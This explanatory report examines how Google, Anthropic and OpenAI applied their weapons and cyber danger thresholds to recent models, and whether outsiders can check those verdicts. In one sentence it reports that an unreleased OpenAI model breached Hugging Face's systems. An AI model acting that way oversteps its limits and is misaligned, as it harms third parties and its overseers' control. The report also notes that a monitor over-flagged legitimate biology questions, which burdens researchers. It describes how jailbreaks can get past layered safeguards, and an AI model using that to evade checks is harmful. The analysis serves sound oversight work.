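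The criticisms were mostly about who decides and on what basis. The CBRN TCL and CCL differ essentially in the words "significant" and "severe", and Google doesn't explain the boundary between them. In the invented example, 5 expected deaths a year might be significant and 5,000 severe, but nothing in the Framework confirms this. The GovAI researcher also found the new governance section thin because it leaves out who can block a release and what happens when internal teams disagree. Google still involves outside experts only "as needed" and doesn't commit to when it will consult them or what it will show them.

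### The newest Gemini models

In February 2026, shortly before releasing Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google released a major upgrade of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which runs on that model. The upgrade scored 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, up from 34.8% for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Google published no safety results at launch, though it had published its findings for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on the day of release. Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google's position was that the upgrade did not trigger the Framework's requirements, but that it had run extra tests and would share them soon. He called the delay unacceptable.

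Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported the results in a summary that Mowshowitz thought far too brief for a leading model. Google ran its CBRN tests in Deep Think mode and found the model below the alert threshold. It nevertheless described the model's abilities in stronger terms, saying that it could provide "highly accurate and actionable information", whereas Gemini 3 Pro had given "occasionally actionable" information. The information still lacked novelty and enough detail on the critical stages of an attack.

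This is better evidence of a higher bar than the Gemini 3 Pro result, because both models compared here used Deep Think. The newer one was more capable, yet it did not reach the alert that the 2.5 version had reached six months earlier. Models do not usually lose knowledge of biology and chemistry from one generation to the next, so Google had probably raised the bar. The higher bar may be justified, but a model that did not reach the alert in 2026 is not necessarily less dangerous than 2.5 Deep Think.

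Gemini 4 Argon, which Google introduced on 30 September 2026, came closer to the new threshold. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google as writing that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" CBRN Uplift Level 1 for biological risks. This is a weaker claim than Google made about Deep Think, which it thought might already have reached the level. But the definition of the level had changed, so the two statements do not show which model is more dangerous.

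Google disclosed more about Argon than it had about Deep Think. It named biology as the concern, whereas for Deep Think it had mentioned only "certain CBRN scenarios and stages". Google DeepMind's report on Argon also has sections on how well the safeguards cover CBRN requests and how well they resist jailbreaks for chemical and biological harm. It had published no results on either subject in August 2025.

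The Indian Express reported in *What is Gemini 4 Argon* that Google first limited Argon to a group of trusted partners because of the model's hacking abilities, and planned to open it to paying developers and Google AI Ultra subscribers before a wider release. The CBRN finding does not seem to have been the reason for the restriction.

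## Whether alerts change what AI companies do

In 2025, three leading AI companies each released a model that they could not show was below their own danger threshold for weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent (a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks) in July, and Google released Deep Think in August.

| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
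|---|---|---|---|
| What set off the decision | Mixed test results, some close to the threshold | A small gain over models already near the threshold | Experts' judgement and the model's general capabilities |
| What the company said it did not know | Whether the model needed the stricter protections | Whether the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm | Whether the model had reached the CCL |
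| Main safeguards | Real-time filters, monitoring, tighter security | Refusal training, two-stage monitoring, bans | Blocking, rate limits, monitoring, bans |

None of the three companies announced that its finding had delayed the release. Google announced Deep Think in May and released it in August, but did not attribute the wait to the alert.

The companies' thresholds are similar but use different baselines. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021 and Anthropic with those available in 2023. Google's baseline is no generative AI.

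### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matches levels of danger with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needs the ASL-3 protections if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. It also needs them if Anthropic has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" that threshold. Version 2.0 of Google's Framework had no such rule for a disputed case.

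The most concrete evidence on Opus 4 came from the small trial in which groups wrote plans for acquiring a bioweapon. Participants with only basic internet resources averaged 25%, and those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%, which Anthropic reported as a 2.53-fold uplift. Anthropic's threat analysis had set the acceptable limit at 2.8-fold and the point of significant additional risk at 5-fold. Opus 4 was below the acceptable limit, but Anthropic considered the result too close to it to rule out the need for ASL-3.

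That was a reasonable way to treat such a noisy number. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 percentage points on each average. Within those margins, the uplift could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3 times, a range that includes both reassuring and alarming results.

Other tests gave conflicting results. On one long virology task the model scored 83%, above the 80% threshold that Anthropic treats as a sign that a model needs ASL-3. On 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat human experts on only 17, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte found substantially more risk in some steps toward a weapon, but also critical errors that would have caused many attackers to fail. Google's experts reported a similar mix for Deep Think.

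Anthropic began preparing the stricter protections before it knew that any model needed them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not required them, but the company expected that a future model might.

Anthropic's main addition was a set of classifiers that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of CBRN material. They focus on universal jailbreaks, which could give an attacker a long chain of useful answers, rather than on single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. Anthropic also limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights, so that stealing such large files would take long enough to notice. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later found the model to be below the threshold.

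### ChatGPT agent

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. ChatGPT agent was the first OpenAI product to receive that rating, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI wrote that it gave the rating as a precaution and had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition.

OpenAI's reason was that its earlier models had already been on the cusp of the High threshold. A series of small improvements from one model to the next could cross it, even if none of them seemed important on its own.

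The last step was small. SecureBio found the agent about as capable as OpenAI's earlier o3 model on tasks that did not depend on searching many sources. But on ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought the agent could give significant uplift, particularly to graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set back a semi-experienced attacker by months.

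OpenAI published the kind of safeguard results that Google left out for Deep Think. On hard prompts written by specialists, the model's training alone produced a safe response about 88% of the time. On another difficult test set, a separate monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous material. If the two safeguards failed independently, roughly 2% of such attempts would get past both (0.12 × 0.16). They probably don't fail independently, since a jailbreak that gets past one may help to get past the other. A patient attacker can also try many times. OpenAI therefore scans conversations for misuse and bans offenders as well.

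Within weeks OpenAI applied the same precautionary rating to the main reasoning model in GPT-5, as it explained in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

### Precaution or formality

All three companies acted before they had proof of danger. A good argument for doing so is that the clearest proof that a model can help someone build a biological weapon would be someone building one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, praised OpenAI's decision on these grounds. NTI's *Risky Business* presents OpenAI's use of the High rating without definitive evidence as an example for other developers to follow.

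On this view, the thresholds did not fail just because the releases went ahead. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using the industry's shared biological threshold mainly to decide when to do more testing or add safeguards. The safeguards also created a burden, much of which falls on biologists with legitimate questions. OpenAI tuned its monitor to catch as much dangerous material as possible, and about a third of what it flagged in the difficult test was acceptable.

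A sceptic would reply that each company set its own threshold, judged its own safeguards and found them good enough. Because the safeguards were ready, following the rules did not require any company to give up a launch. The three releases therefore don't show whether the companies would have waited if their safeguards had been inadequate.

### OpenAI's pause over Astra

A better test came in August 2026, though it concerned cyberattacks rather than CBRN weapons. OpenAI concluded it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had "Critical" cyber capabilities, the level above High. It published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*.

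OpenAI then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also slowed the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the Preparedness Framework required.

In September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. A model at that level, if suitably equipped, can find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended software and work out attacks on them without human direction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company delayed parts of development and release over several weeks to strengthen and test its protections. It then released the model but restricted access to its strongest cyber tools.

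At least one company has therefore held back. OpenAI described Astra in almost the same words Google had used about Deep Think. But OpenAI stopped some of its work, whereas Google released its model on the day it published the finding. One reason for the difference is that OpenAI's Critical level requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

The evidence was also more concrete. During testing, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and combined them, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

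Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody can safely let a model demonstrate a biological attack in the same way. A company that pauses after its model hacks real software might not pause over experts' estimates of how much a model would help someone carry out a biological attack.

OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Google had revised its threshold within two months of Deep Think's alert. Companies have good reason to revise such rules as they gain experience, but this means they may change the rules just as the rules begin to matter.

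Anthropic had already loosened its own commitment to pause. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to halt development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which is when the pressure to keep going is likely to be strongest.

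### Whether outsiders can check the verdicts

A company can follow its rules and still misjudge a model. Some AI safety researchers argued in 2025 that this might already have happened with o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which their developers had placed below the relevant thresholds. Both models outperformed expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and no public test had ruled out that they could substantially help an amateur.

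Anthropic's planning trial came closest to such a test, but Anthropic ran it on its own models and published little about why it considered a 2.8-fold uplift acceptable. The critics argued that the companies had not shown o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro to be under the threshold. They did not claim that either model was probably over it. They wanted companies to state their uncertainty, preferably in numbers, and to let independent experts examine the evidence and publish their own conclusions.

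Weak tests are not evidence that a model is dangerous. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gave the companies some support, since it found no large benefit to novices from mid-2025 models. But the results came out in 2026, so the companies could not have relied on them when they made their decisions.

Outsiders also need the evidence in time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and had still not published a model card two weeks later. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent breach of promises Google made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. The White House promises included publishing safety reports for major new models more powerful than the existing state of the art.

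Google answered that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It did not say whether British or American government evaluators had examined the model, although it had given earlier Gemini models to Britain's institute. OpenAI was also at fault, since it had published its report on a research tool weeks after the tool's release. Deep Think's model card came out on the same day as the model, which was a clear improvement on these delays.

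Even prompt disclosure did not prevent confusion. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reported that Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert threshold but had not exceeded any critical threshold. Google had left open whether the model had exceeded the critical threshold for CBRN.

The companies' case for secrecy is strongest for threat models, which Google withheld to avoid helping attackers. OpenAI gave a similar reason for publishing only a summary of its internal safeguards report. Anthropic also keeps some test thresholds and results private but shares its complete assessment with outside red-teamers and evaluation partners.

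That last arrangement is a sensible compromise because it lets people outside the company check sensitive evidence without giving it to everyone. The public would learn more if those people could also say whether they agreed with the verdict, and they could do so without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

### Firmer commitments and clearer tests

Outsiders can at least check what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic). A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54%.

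The scores involve judgement, and they measure written commitments rather than conduct. A low score shows how little an outsider can predict from a company's documents, not that the company handles risk badly. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Version 2.0 of Google's Framework is similarly worded, with a response plan that "may involve" a pause.

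The wording also has legal consequences, because a company that has promised only to consider a pause cannot easily break that promise. California's SB-53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for developers that violate their own. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

Anthropic also received the top score before it adopted its new pause policy. The assessment favours a firm commitment to pause when safeguards fall short, and Anthropic later weakened its commitment.

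Even with better wording, companies would still have to decide what "significant" uplift means. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, propose defining it before a test begins. The researchers, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, specify who counts as a non-expert, which stages of an attack the test must cover and how large the attack must be (at least 100 casualties).

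They then define "material uplift" by comparing plans people write with a model to plans people write with ordinary internet access. Experts grade the plans without knowing which are which. To meet the definition, the model must improve at least one measure of quality by a statistically significant amount that is at least 10% of that measure's range. It must do so both when people start from scratch and when they revise an existing plan.

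The researchers tried this on an unreleased model with 527 participants. Experts rated the model's instruction expert-level or better in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the type of weapon, which exceeded the study's threshold for all four types. Yet only the radiological plans met the test for material uplift. Google's evaluation of Deep Think also relied on specialists grading the model's answers, and they may see expert-level help that does not greatly improve what a novice produces.

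Before wider release, the developers added training against the radiological misuse they had found and updated the model's content filters. They then repeated the test and found the model below the thresholds. So a more exact threshold led to the same kind of response as the vaguer ones, but it came with a published rule for deciding when the safeguards had worked.

The proposal has weaknesses. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only estimate whether they would succeed. The 10% minimum is a choice rather than a known boundary between safe and dangerous. Amazon's own staff also helped write and apply the criteria.

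The criteria are also better at confirming danger than at ruling it out. With about 45 people in most groups, a modest but real benefit could fail to reach statistical significance. A model that helped novices write plans from scratch but did not help them improve existing ones would not count as giving material uplift. Anthropic and Google added safeguards in 2025 because they could not show that their models were below the threshold. A company that treated a model as safe because it did not meet the criteria for material uplift would release the same kind of model without those safeguards.
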